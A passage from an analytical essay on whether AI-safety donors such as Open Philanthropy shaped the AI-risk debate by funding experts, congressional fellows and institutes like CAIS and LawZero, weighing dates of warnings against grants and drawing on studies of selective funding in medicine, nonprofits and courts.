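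Many funded advisers stay in policy or public service after their fellowships end. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme by then was still in one of those fields. However, Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon, and the first few groups had not had long to leave. If the pattern has lasted, the fellowship supplies Congress with some of the permanent staff it has failed to recruit, as well as temporary help for a year, and donors have paid for the first stage of those careers.

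Horizon has more Republican connections than its critics on the right suggest. The Washington Examiner found that by late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. Republican offices may value the fellows' support for controls on chip exports to China. Horizon says one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make American chipmakers serve domestic buyers first.

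Banks's office would not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Many national security conservatives want to keep advanced chips from China for military reasons, so Banks could easily have written it without a fellow. His case also shows that someone can advance a donor's priorities without sharing the donor's philosophy. That may help Horizon now that the Trump administration has made effective altruism an enemy. Forlini says critics regard the administration's campaign as a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI.

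### Did catastrophic risk crowd out other concerns?

Critics in 2023 worried more about Congress's limited attention than about any single bill. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian believed that Congress would tire of AI quickly and said "we get one shot". If he was right, every hearing on rogue AI would take the place of a hearing on something else. Hiday answered that analysts "can, and should" discuss both sets of issues.

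Congress kept working on AI. Quartz reported that it twice considered and rejected a ban on state AI rules in 2025. The same year, it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That law addresses an existing harm, while proposals for licensing aimed at catastrophic risk did not advance. Lawmakers have also proposed the GUARD Act, which would make chatbots check their users' ages. According to Transformer, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by the summer. That count shows a great deal of attention to AI, but it includes bills on every AI subject, so it does not show how lawmakers divided their attention between present harms and future catastrophe.

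In survey experiments published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a similar idea on the public. They showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, and then asked about their concerns. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that one fear drives out another. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because committees have limited time for hearings.

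The fellows' work gives little support to the strongest version of the charge, that the Horizon fellowship focuses only on extinction. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows had worked on technology infrastructure in Africa, a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests, and auditing AI tools for fairness. He naturally chose examples that answered his critics, but they are hard to reconcile with that charge.

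A narrower version of the charge may still be true, that some senators gave bias and privacy less time in 2023 because the people most worried about catastrophe had well-paid allies in influential offices. Senators were then deciding which issues AI policy should cover. Raji's allies, among them Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union, were still organising briefings, and she thought the other side was far better funded and coordinated. But Congress had struggled to regulate technology companies long before Horizon existed, and those companies have spent heavily on lobbying. Meta alone spent $26 million in 2025, about five times what Horizon spent on everything in 2024. To separate Horizon's effect from theirs, a researcher would have to compare how offices with and without fellows divided their time before and after the fellows arrived.

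## Did the warnings come before the money?

Most of the famous people who warn about AI did so before any of the donors in this dispute paid them, though the younger ones mostly got a grant first. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, is hard to classify because Open Philanthropy was funding his laboratory six years before he began warning about AI.

The order of events matters for two of the critics' claims. A grant can hardly have bought a warning that someone had already published, so early warnings count against PURCHASE. A grant also can't have given someone a reputation they already had, so earlier standing counts against CREATION. Eliezer Yudkowsky's case counts against PURCHASE, because he was writing about dangerous AI years before the large donors found him. But it doesn't count against CREATION, because he had no degree or academic post, and donors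 paid for the institute where he made his name.

### Warnings before there were donors

The modern warning dates back to at least 1960. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematics professor, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His main example was a checkers program that learned from past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He argued that people therefore had to be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted, which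 is close to what researchers now call alignment. Wiener credited the fear of machine rule to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, and Tech Policy Press traces today's talk of existential risk back to Wiener.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than every human at intellectual work could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. He held research positions at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory at the time, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Only that condition is a warning. Good was more hopeful than Wiener and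 thought human survival depended on building such a machine soon.

Nobody built a lasting institution around the idea until Yudkowsky, aged 20, founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first private donors were paying to bring about superhuman AI sooner. Campos and Schiff say the institute turned to the dangers in 2005, but the shift was more gradual, since Yudkowsky had published a book-length plan for making AI "friendly" in 2001. Either way, his worry undercut the project his donors were paying for, which is the reverse of PURCHASE.

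Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, was one of the first people to fund warnings about superhuman AI. He began giving to the institute in 2006 and became its lead donor. Yudkowsky introduced him to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and Thiel became the first investor in their company, DeepMind, an early attempt to build superhuman AI.

Nick Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the threats to human survival in a 2002 paper, while he was teaching at Yale. He then opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from James Martin, a technology author who had endowed a school there. The institute opened in 2005 and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, though Campos and Schiff date them to 2003 and 2013. Their own citation of the book gives the correct year. Even with a 2005 opening, the institute is four years older than effective altruism.

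### Donors who were converts

Several donors had been persuaded by the people they later funded. Jaan Tallinn became interested after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, five months before he announced his $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Musk and others also pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015 but gave far less, although Campos and Schiff describe the $1 billion as a donation.

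Holden Karnofsky took longer to convince. In 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and declined to recommend it to donors. Open Philanthropy's first AI grant, about $1.2 million in 2015, added money to the research competition that Musk's gift had started. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 "despite strong reservations" about the institute's research, and in 2017 it gave another $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy admitted that in 2016 it had found the technical quality of MIRI's work hard to evaluate.

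This history does not fit well with the claim that rich people already held a belief and hired experts to voice it. It does give some support to critics who say that money created the experts. A funder that was unsure how good the work was still paid for the institute that made Yudkowsky's career possible, and people who later saw his position there could easily have assumed that somebody had checked the quality of his work.

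### Eleven people by date

The table counts a grant to someone's institute or laboratory as a grant to that person. It treats FLI as a main donor because Musk's money paid for its early grants. Each date is for the person's first clear public warning, though an earlier remark might turn up for almost anyone. In his 1995 textbook, for example, Stuart Russell already asked what would happen if AI succeeded.

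| Person | First clear public warning | Standing at the time | First known grant from a main donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norbert Wiener | 1960, article in *Science* | MIT professor, founder of cybernetics | None |
| I. J. Good | 1965, paper on "ultraintelligent" machines | Research mathematician at Oxford | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2001, online book | No degree or academic post | 2006, from Thiel; 2016, $500,000 from Open Philanthropy |
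| Nick Bostrom | 2002, paper on existential risks | Philosopher teaching at Yale | 2015, $1.5 million from FLI |
| Jason Matheny | 2007, paper on human extinction in general | Public health researcher at Johns Hopkins | 2019, $55 million to his think tank, CSET |
| Stuart Russell | 2014, newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and others | Berkeley professor and textbook author | 2015, about $340,000 from FLI |
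| Geoffrey Hinton | 2023, on leaving Google | Turing Award winner | None known |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023, open letter and essays | Turing Award winner, head of a leading laboratory | 2017, $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2022, paper on existential risk | Finishing a doctorate at Berkeley | 2020, doctoral fellowship from Open Philanthropy |
| Ethan Perez | 2022, paper on worrying tendencies in language models | Researcher at Anthropic | 2020, the same fellowship |
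| Jacob Coxon | 2026, on leaving Anthropic | Three years at OpenAI and Anthropic | 2022, reportedly a $20,159 scholarship |

Seven of the eleven warned about AI before receiving any known grant, but Bengio, Hendrycks, Perez and Coxon did not. Seven were also already established when the money arrived, while Yudkowsky, Hendrycks, Perez and Coxon were little known. Matheny's 2007 paper was not mainly about AI, so his early date is weaker evidence than the others. But by the time CSET opened he had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and had little need of a grant to get a hearing in Washington.

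Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI probably owes its existence to Open Philanthropy, but his reputation predated the grant and was one of the reasons for it. In 2016 he already had about $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, as well as the FLI money. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to launch the centre, more than two and a half times the other three combined. Its staff understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and they knew of no other donor likely to provide it soon. Open Philanthropy thought him more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of his seniority, and also "an effective communicator".

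Hinton is the hardest of the eleven for the critics to explain. He did much of the work that made modern AI possible, and he left a senior job at Google in May 2023, citing his growing concern about the technology. Mannie (2023) reported the following month that Hinton and Bengio were both saying AI could wipe out humanity.

The younger researchers got their money much earlier in their careers. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* records about $2.3 million for ten doctoral students in 2020, or $230,000 each over five years. Open Philanthropy chose them from more than 380 applicants for their academic excellence, technical knowledge and careful reasoning, and for their interest in making AI's long-term effects "a central focus of their research". The first class, in 2018, had seven fellows from more than 180 applicants and cost $1.135 million, according to an earlier Good Ventures record.

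The criteria are evidence against PURCHASE, because applicants had to show an interest in the subject before they could get funding. When Hendrycks won his fellowship, he was a second-year student already working on what Open Philanthropy called "the components necessary for safe AI". But CREATION is still possible for him and Perez, since the donor supported both of them before the public had heard of either. Their academic ability doesn't rule this out, because a strong machine learning student without a fellowship would probably still have become an expert in something, but perhaps not in AI risk.

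### Who paid for the extinction statement?

Hendrycks went on to lead the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. On 30 May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of professors. The statement probably did more than any other event in this history to make extinction a respectable subject for politicians.

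Open Philanthropy gave CAIS $10.6 million in about six months. The $5.2 million sometimes cited is only the first of several grants. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* records that grant as $5.16 million for general support in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* lists another $1.43 million in February 2023 for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes. A further Good Ventures record shows $4.03 million for general support in April 2023, the month before the statement.

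Open Philanthropy had helped pay for both Hendrycks's doctorate and his organisation, CAIS. If he and his staff had published the statement under their own names, critics could fairly have said they were repeating their funder's view. Open Philanthropy's money paid for the staff and time to collect signatures, but it could not have bought Hinton's signature. The statement drew attention mainly because Hinton and Bengio signed it, and neither man owed any of his standing to Open Philanthropy.

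Many of the signatories were independent of the donors, but defenders sometimes treat them all as independent. Among the signatories, Russell had received a grant, as had Bengio's laboratory. Sam Altman was also a grantee on a loose enough definition, since OpenAI, where he was chief executive, had taken $30 million from Open Philanthropy. The number of professors who had received money is not known. A count would be useful only if it separated people whose careers depended on a grant from those for whom it was one of several sources of research money.

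In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a final $1.87 million for CAIS, which it called an "exit grant" and expected to cover about a year of operations. The grant record does not explain why it ended its support. Still, a donor that mainly wanted publicity for extinction risk would have had little reason to stop funding CAIS five months after its greatest success.

### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

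Bengio's first grant came long before his warning. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $2.4 million over four years for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, now called Mila, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators to study AI safety. Its staff reported "significant overlap between his perspective on AI safety and ours". They also wanted to fund him because many of the most talented machine learning researchers spent time in his laboratory, and he could help bring them into AI safety research.

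In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading an advance copy of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood its argument about losing control of AI but still believed that the field was on a good path and that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two its command of language impressed him, and GPT-4 seemed to reason better still. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, and signed FLI's letter calling for a pause on more powerful systems. In May 2023 he set out his fears in detail in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*.

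The two accounts are compatible. Bengio says he thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, so he could have agreed with Open Philanthropy about that in 2017 without being frightened himself. But his essay doesn't mention the grant, and a reader trying to judge what influenced him should know about it.

Open Philanthropy's grant is a poor explanation for his change of mind. It paid $400,000 a year, which was all he said he could use, to a laboratory that the funder considered "already fairly well-funded". The grant should have run out around 2021, and he was not alarmed at any point during it. Open Philanthropy did have some leverage, because it warned that it would probably not renew the grant if half or more of the money went to research it did not find promising. That could have influenced what his students worked on, but it does not explain why he became afraid in the winter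 of 2022–23, when he and millions of other people were trying ChatGPT for the first time.

An indirect effect is easier to believe. Russell wrote *Human Compatible* while leading a centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to launch, and Bengio says the book made him more aware of the danger. The 2017 grant also encouraged Bengio's students to talk to other safety researchers. When the evidence changed in 2023, he already knew the argument that made sense of it. A critic can reasonably call that influence, but it worked by exposing him to an argument he was well able to reject, and he set it aside for several years.

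### LawZero's donors

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI, on 3 June 2025, two years after his first warnings. It is working on "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could monitor AI systems that act. LawZero (2025) named FLI, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among its first donors, and Fortune (2025) put their gifts at $30 million.

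Bengio already had both his view and his reputation when donors backed LawZero, so opponents who cite its funding as the reason for his alarm have the order wrong. The donors did give him a bigger platform, with a research staff of more than 15 at the launch, and they would have been much less likely to do so if he had concluded in 2023 that the danger was imaginary.

Public money has since overtaken the safety donors' contributions. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced C$300 million for LawZero. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) described the money as secured, but LawZero's own press release (LawZero, 2026) calls it a commitment of "up to" that amount. Even if LawZero received only a good part of it, that would be several times what the safety donors had given. The money will pay for an office in Berlin and computing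 power in Canada.

The two governments' support shows that LawZero appeals to people well outside effective altruism, but it doesn't purely reflect agreement with Bengio's fears. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, spoke of strengthening "Canada's sovereign AI capacity", and a government can want a famous scientist and a large data centre at home whether or not it expects AI to escape control. The donors' early money may also have helped LawZero win this support, since it had a team and a research plan to show by the time the governments decided.

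### Prominence is another matter

The critics' best reply is to accept most of these dates and argue that paying to spread an old idea still changes the debate by making the idea prominent. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* puts the point too strongly when it claims that the discussion "did not arise organically" and that a well-funded network did much to shape it. As an account of the idea's origin, this leaves out Wiener, Good and several decades in which no such network existed. The claim is much more plausible if it is about how a few people's worry became a profession.

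Wiener's case supports the critics. He was famous and published his warning in one of the world's leading scientific journals, but no field of research followed. Within about a decade of Musk's gift, there were institutes, fellowships and advisers in the Senate devoted to the same basic worry. Campos and Schiff, whose history is hardly hostile, think it is difficult to overstate how much Open Philanthropy's money mattered. They say the money let the funder express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels.

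But the technology also changed. Wiener was warning about a program that played checkers, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Funding and AI capabilities both grew quickly after 2015, so a list of dates cannot fully separate their effects. The timing of Hinton's and Bengio's warnings helps a little. Open Philanthropy had been making AI grants for seven years before ChatGPT without either of them sounding the alarm, and both did so within about six months of its release. It looks as though the technology changed their minds, and donors' earlier spending meant that FLI and CAIS were there with letters to sign when it did.

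Bill Joy's case gives a rough idea of what can happen without such organisations. In 2000 Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, caused a sensation with an essay in *Wired* warning that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He had at least as much standing as Bostrom, and far more than Yudkowsky, but no donor built an institute around his warning, and few people in the current dispute mention him. One case proves little, especially as Joy moved on to other work. But a table of people who are prominent now necessarily leaves out those who warned and were forgotten, and one would need to study them to find out how much the money mattered.

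Comparing dates has other limits. Grant databases omit many private gifts, so a person's first known grant may not be their first. People can also adjust what they say in the hope of future funding. That hope is unlikely to have influenced Bostrom in 2002, when there was almost no money available. By 2020, any ambitious student could see that Open Philanthropy would pay $230,000 to someone with the right interests, so a warning published before a grant would be weaker evidence of independence than it was in 2002.

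It may be possible to compare those students with people who narrowly missed out. Open Philanthropy turned down more than 370 applicants for its 2020 fellowship, and some of them must have been nearly as good as the ten it chose.

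## Can funding tilt a field without changing anyone's mind?

Yes. When a donor pays people who already hold a view to stay in a field, those people publish more and train more of the next generation, so their view gains ground even if nobody lies or changes their mind. This happened in research on heart drugs, and patients died as a result. AI safety donors have favoured people who share their concerns, though they have also paid some who think the danger is small. It is hard to tell how far their money has shifted the balance, because they don't publish the views of the applicants they reject.

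### A field of 1,000 researchers

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young AI researchers, 100 are worried that AI could cause a catastrophe and 900 are not. If 5 per cent of each group stay in the field and the rest leave for other work, 50 people remain, and 5 of them are worried. The worried share is still 10 per cent.

Now suppose a donor offers salaries to 50 of the 95 worried people who were about to leave. The field grows to 100 people, of whom 55 are worried. The worried share has risen from 10 to 55 per cent, although none of the 1,000 researchers has changed their mind.

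The donor may have picked the 50 ablest of the 95. Funding would then have tracked merit and still changed the balance of the field. Defenders who point to the quality of the people funded are therefore not answering the charge of SELECTION. To answer it, they would need to show what happened to equally able people who weren't worried. If the donor had offered its 50 salaries to the ablest of all 950 people who were leaving, about 5 would have gone to worried researchers, assuming that worry and ability are unrelated, and the worried share would have stayed at 10 per cent.

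A donor that looks only among the worried also has less talent to choose from. To fill 50 places from 950 people, it needs only the top 5 per cent, but to fill them from 95 it must take about the top half. Real programmes, such as Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship, can be much more selective. But many of their applicants presumably share the donor's interest already, so a high rejection rate doesn't mean the donor searched the whole field.

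A defender could fairly object that 10 per cent is not a neutral starting point, since companies also pay people to stay. Suppose AI companies had already hired another 90 researchers who weren't worried. The field would then have had 140 people before the donor arrived, fewer than 4 per cent of them worried, and the donor's 50 salaries would raise that share to 29 per cent. That is still well above 10 per cent, but part of the rise only offsets the companies' hiring. And if the danger is real, the field in which 55 per cent are worried is closer to the truth than the original one, in which 10 per cent were.

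### Honest researchers and deadly drugs

The philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe a case where the same process ended badly. In the 1970s many cardiologists thought drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make the heartbeat worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks to measure rather than years.

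Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding and published a great deal, and the companies arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate such drugs. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that they made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs may have killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

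Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before the industry began to fund him. The companies did not need to change his opinion, because they had picked him for it. Many of the researchers they funded were honest enough to help lead the trial that exposed the drugs. Holman and Bruner argue that three conditions were enough to mislead the field: researchers began with different methods, the profession rewarded productive researchers, and companies could choose whom to make productive.

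To rule out unconscious influence from money, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whose funding could not affect their judgement. Each chooses between giving a drug, which works 45 per cent of the time, and withholding it, which works 50 per cent of the time. In every round, each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option looks better to them. They then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with.

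The researchers measure success in different ways, so the drug looks better in some people's trials than in others'. In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that someone leaves, and the newcomer who replaces them copies an existing researcher's methods. A researcher who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be copied.

Then a company starts paying for extra trials by anyone whose methods make the drug look more than 3 percentage points better than it is. These researchers then produce more of the evidence their colleagues see and train more of the newcomers. Someone who ran 75 trials a round and gets money for 100 more is 2.3 times as likely to be copied as an unfunded colleague still running 75. Holman and Bruner found that even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and that larger amounts did more harm. Differences in method sometimes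 kept the simulated researchers from settling on the better option even without funding, so the company's money worsened an existing weakness. When everyone used the same methods, the company had nobody to favour and its money did no harm.

The most surprising result is that, in the simulation, an independent public agency increased the bias by funding the best researchers. Suppose the agency funds anyone who runs at least 75 trials. A researcher who can manage only 60 doesn't qualify, but if the company pays for another 20, the same researcher gets public money too. The agency helped only when it ignored the trials that the company had paid for.

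Parts of this fit AI safety well. At MATS, mentors can pass methods and assumptions to fellows, much as in the simulation. New funders such as governments and the OpenAI Foundation will look for applicants with a strong record, and many people built theirs with funding from Open Philanthropy or Jaan Tallinn, so the new money may go to much the same people as before.

Other parts fit less well. The company in the simulation profits from the worse treatment, whereas an AI safety donor is trying to back whoever is right. If the donor succeeds, the same process would move the field towards the truth. The simulation shows that selective funding can mislead honest people, but it can't show whether AI safety donors have done so. The heart-drug story also ended with a trial that counted deaths. No trial can settle whether AI will cause human extinction, so a mistaken consensus could last much longer,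 whether it overestimated or underestimated the risk.

### What selection does to a warning

Choosing experts because they are worried also makes their warnings weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener puts the chance of a serious danger at 20 per cent. An expert whom a donor chose for being worried warns 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 80 per cent of the time when it isn't, so a warning raises the listener's estimate only to about 22 per cent. An independent expert warns 60 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't, so a warning raises the estimate to about 43 per cent. A listener who doesn't know how the donor's expert was chosen could therefore end up with an estimate about twice as high as the evidence justifies.

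Selection removes most of the value of a warning but doesn't reduce the value of a reassurance. On the same figures, the hand-picked expert gives no warning 10 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 20 per cent of the time when it isn't. For the independent expert, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. Both ratios are one half, so in either case the listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is real should fall from 20 to about 11 per cent. When someone paid by a safety donor concludes that a danger is small, that conclusion deserves close attention, as does a warning from an AI company's own employee.

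In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico story from the winter of 2023–24, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he thought people in the industry who talked about existential threats "believe what they're saying". He also wondered why hardly any groups with technology money ever asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. Sincere people were giving him an unbalanced picture, because donors had paid for more people to talk about one danger than the other.

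### Charities that echo their donors

US agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider public comments. A regulator who hears the same argument from an oil company and an environmental charity will probably take it more seriously than if only the company had made it. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether companies take advantage of this by matching comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with donations by the charitable foundations of large American companies. The sample included 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had commented at least once.

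A donation in the previous year made a nonprofit 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. Its wording was also closer to the donor's than other nonprofits' wording was, especially in the year after a donation. When a company's recent grantees also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment. The economists compared each company-nonprofit pair with itself over time, so a lasting friendship or shared interest can't explain the pattern.

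Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may sell their comments, which would be PURCHASE. Or companies may find nonprofits that already agree with them on the current issue and give them the means to speak, which would be SELECTION followed by AMPLIFICATION. The researchers can't rule out either, though they suggest that companies would have to be remarkably good at finding nonprofits that already agree with them for the second explanation to account for everything. They cite one case that looks more like a sale. A professional body for children's dentists received $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation, and its statements on soft drinks went from calling them "a significant factor" in tooth decay to calling the evidence "unclear".

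Even the innocent version can mislead a regulator who doesn't know about the donation and counts the nonprofit as independent support. Most corporate giving is probably not politically motivated. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, estimated that 6.3 per cent of it may be.

AI safety funding is only partly comparable. The companies were protecting their profits, and a regulator would have had to search tax forms to discover the link. Open Philanthropy had no product to protect and published most of its grants. However, an official still has to think to look for them, and the donor-advised funds behind much of Horizon's money hide the original donors. Researchers could apply the same method to AI rules by checking whether a group's public comments become more like those of a donor's other grantees after it receives a grant.

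### Judges at a beachside course

Funding can also change minds, and the best evidence comes from the American courts. In 1976 the law professor Henry Manne started an intensive two-week economics course for federal judges, with substantial funding from companies and pro-business foundations. Judges attended for free at a beachside hotel and could bring their families. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended. The teachers included Milton Friedman and, for some balance, the more liberal Paul Samuelson.

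Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, examined the judges' decisions after the course. The organisers admitted judges first-come, first-served and for years had more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. This let the economists compare judges who had just taken the course with colleagues who took it in other years. They used about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences.

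After the course, appeal judges used more economic language and became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against the agencies that enforce labour and environmental law. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted person to prison, even though the course did not emphasise criminal law. The judges seem to have learned a general way of thinking and applied it to other subjects.

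These judges had jobs for life, so PURCHASE is an unlikely explanation. SELECTION is harder to rule out. In some versions of the analysis, judges were already turning against the agencies in the years before they attended, so the course's effect may be smaller than the headline figure. The design also measures effects only in the first few years after attendance. The judges learned ordinary economics, and many of them, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, were grateful for it. Whether the donors bought influence or paid for a good education depends largely on whether the economics was right.

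A donor-funded course on AI risk could have a similar effect on a congressional aide. But the judges are a clearer test of the effect of teaching than anything in AI safety, because the organisers of their course did not choose among them. People usually take an introductory AI safety course because the subject already interests or worries them, and MATS and Horizon then choose among applicants. If a worried student finishes such a course more worried, both selection and persuasion have played a part, and an outsider would struggle to say how much each contributed.

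### What Open Philanthropy learned from other fields

Open Philanthropy published a study of how donors had built fields in the past, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017). Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work.

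| Field | Main source of money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Foundations and the US government, roughly $10 million to $20 million by 1980 | Bioethicists displaced doctors as the authorities on medical ethics |
| Law and economics | Conservative foundations, at least $4.45 million in 1985–89 | Programmes at Harvard, Yale and other leading law schools |
| Geriatrics in the US | The Hartford Foundation, $451 million by 2012 | Much faster growth in training and research |
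| Environmentalism in the US | Mostly individuals and small donors | A mass movement that no foundation planned |
| Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology | A few philanthropists | Little acceptance among scientists |

Bioethics is the critics' best precedent. In the 1960s and 1970s, new technologies such as heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Foundations paid theologians, philosophers and others to work on them at new institutes, and these people were the recognised experts when government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of medical schools did. A fairly small sum had helped create a new class of authorities, many of whom saw medical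 ethics differently from the doctors they replaced.

Defenders of AI safety donors can cite the same history in their favor. Doctors had neglected the subject, much as most computer scientists neglected alignment, and somebody had to do the work. The case shows that donors can create experts, but not that doing so is wrong, since people still argue about whether the change was for the better.

Money has not always been enough. Muehlhauser suggests that advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) went to the public before doing much science. They also insulted researchers in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. He allows that the ideas may just not have been feasible. If prominent computer scientists had rejected AI safety as firmly, donors might have kept it alive without winning it much influence.

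These case studies are weaker evidence than the studies of judges and charities. He looked fairly thoroughly only at bioethics, and spent fewer than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, which includes law and economics. He also relied on cases with good published histories, and people write more histories of fields that succeed. He says he can't be sure what would have happened without the donors. The report is better evidence of Open Philanthropy's intentions, since it shows the organization publicly setting out to build a field and looking for methods that had worked.

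### Have the donors paid people who disagree?

Donors have sometimes paid for arguments against their own view, which they would have had no reason to do if they cared only about conclusions. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could move its estimates of AI risk far enough in either direction, but FTX collapsed before the contest closed. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller version in 2023, the AI Worldviews Contest, and divided $225,000 among six essays. At least five of them argued that AI was less alarming, or would progress more slowly, than many people in AI safety expected. One was called "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default", and another "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe".

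Open Philanthropy has supported sceptics in longer-term jobs too. The philosopher David Thorstad was working at an Oxford institute that Open Philanthropy helped to fund when he wrote *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a critique of the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself. He also reviewed a report on dangerous AI by Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith published Thorstad's review alongside that of another reviewer, although Thorstad put the chance of the catastrophe described in the report at 0.00002 per cent and the other reviewer put it above 77 per cent.

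Some people the donors have paid later did things that many in AI safety disliked. In April 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had long funded, to start Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Coefficient Giving continued to fund Epoch after they left.

These examples are evidence against the idea that the donors demand a fixed conclusion, but they are weaker evidence about the balance of the field. The prize money was less than 0.5 per cent of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI in 2024, even on the lowest estimate. A prize also pays for one finished essay, whereas a salary or a research centre pays for years of papers and students. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, researchers gain influence by producing more and by training newcomers, and a single prize helps with neither for long.

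Most of these sceptics also accepted that catastrophic risk from AI was worth studying, even if they thought the risk was small. People like them could meet Open Philanthropy's early fellowship criteria, but a researcher who regarded the whole subject as a distraction could not.

The fairest test would compare equally able applicants who hold different views. Coefficient Giving must have thousands of old applications, many of which probably show what the applicant thought about AI risk. If outside assessors scored these for quality without seeing the applicant's views or the final decision, researchers could then check whether worried applicants were more likely to get a grant than equally good sceptics. The test would still miss people who never applied.

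### Who stays quiet?

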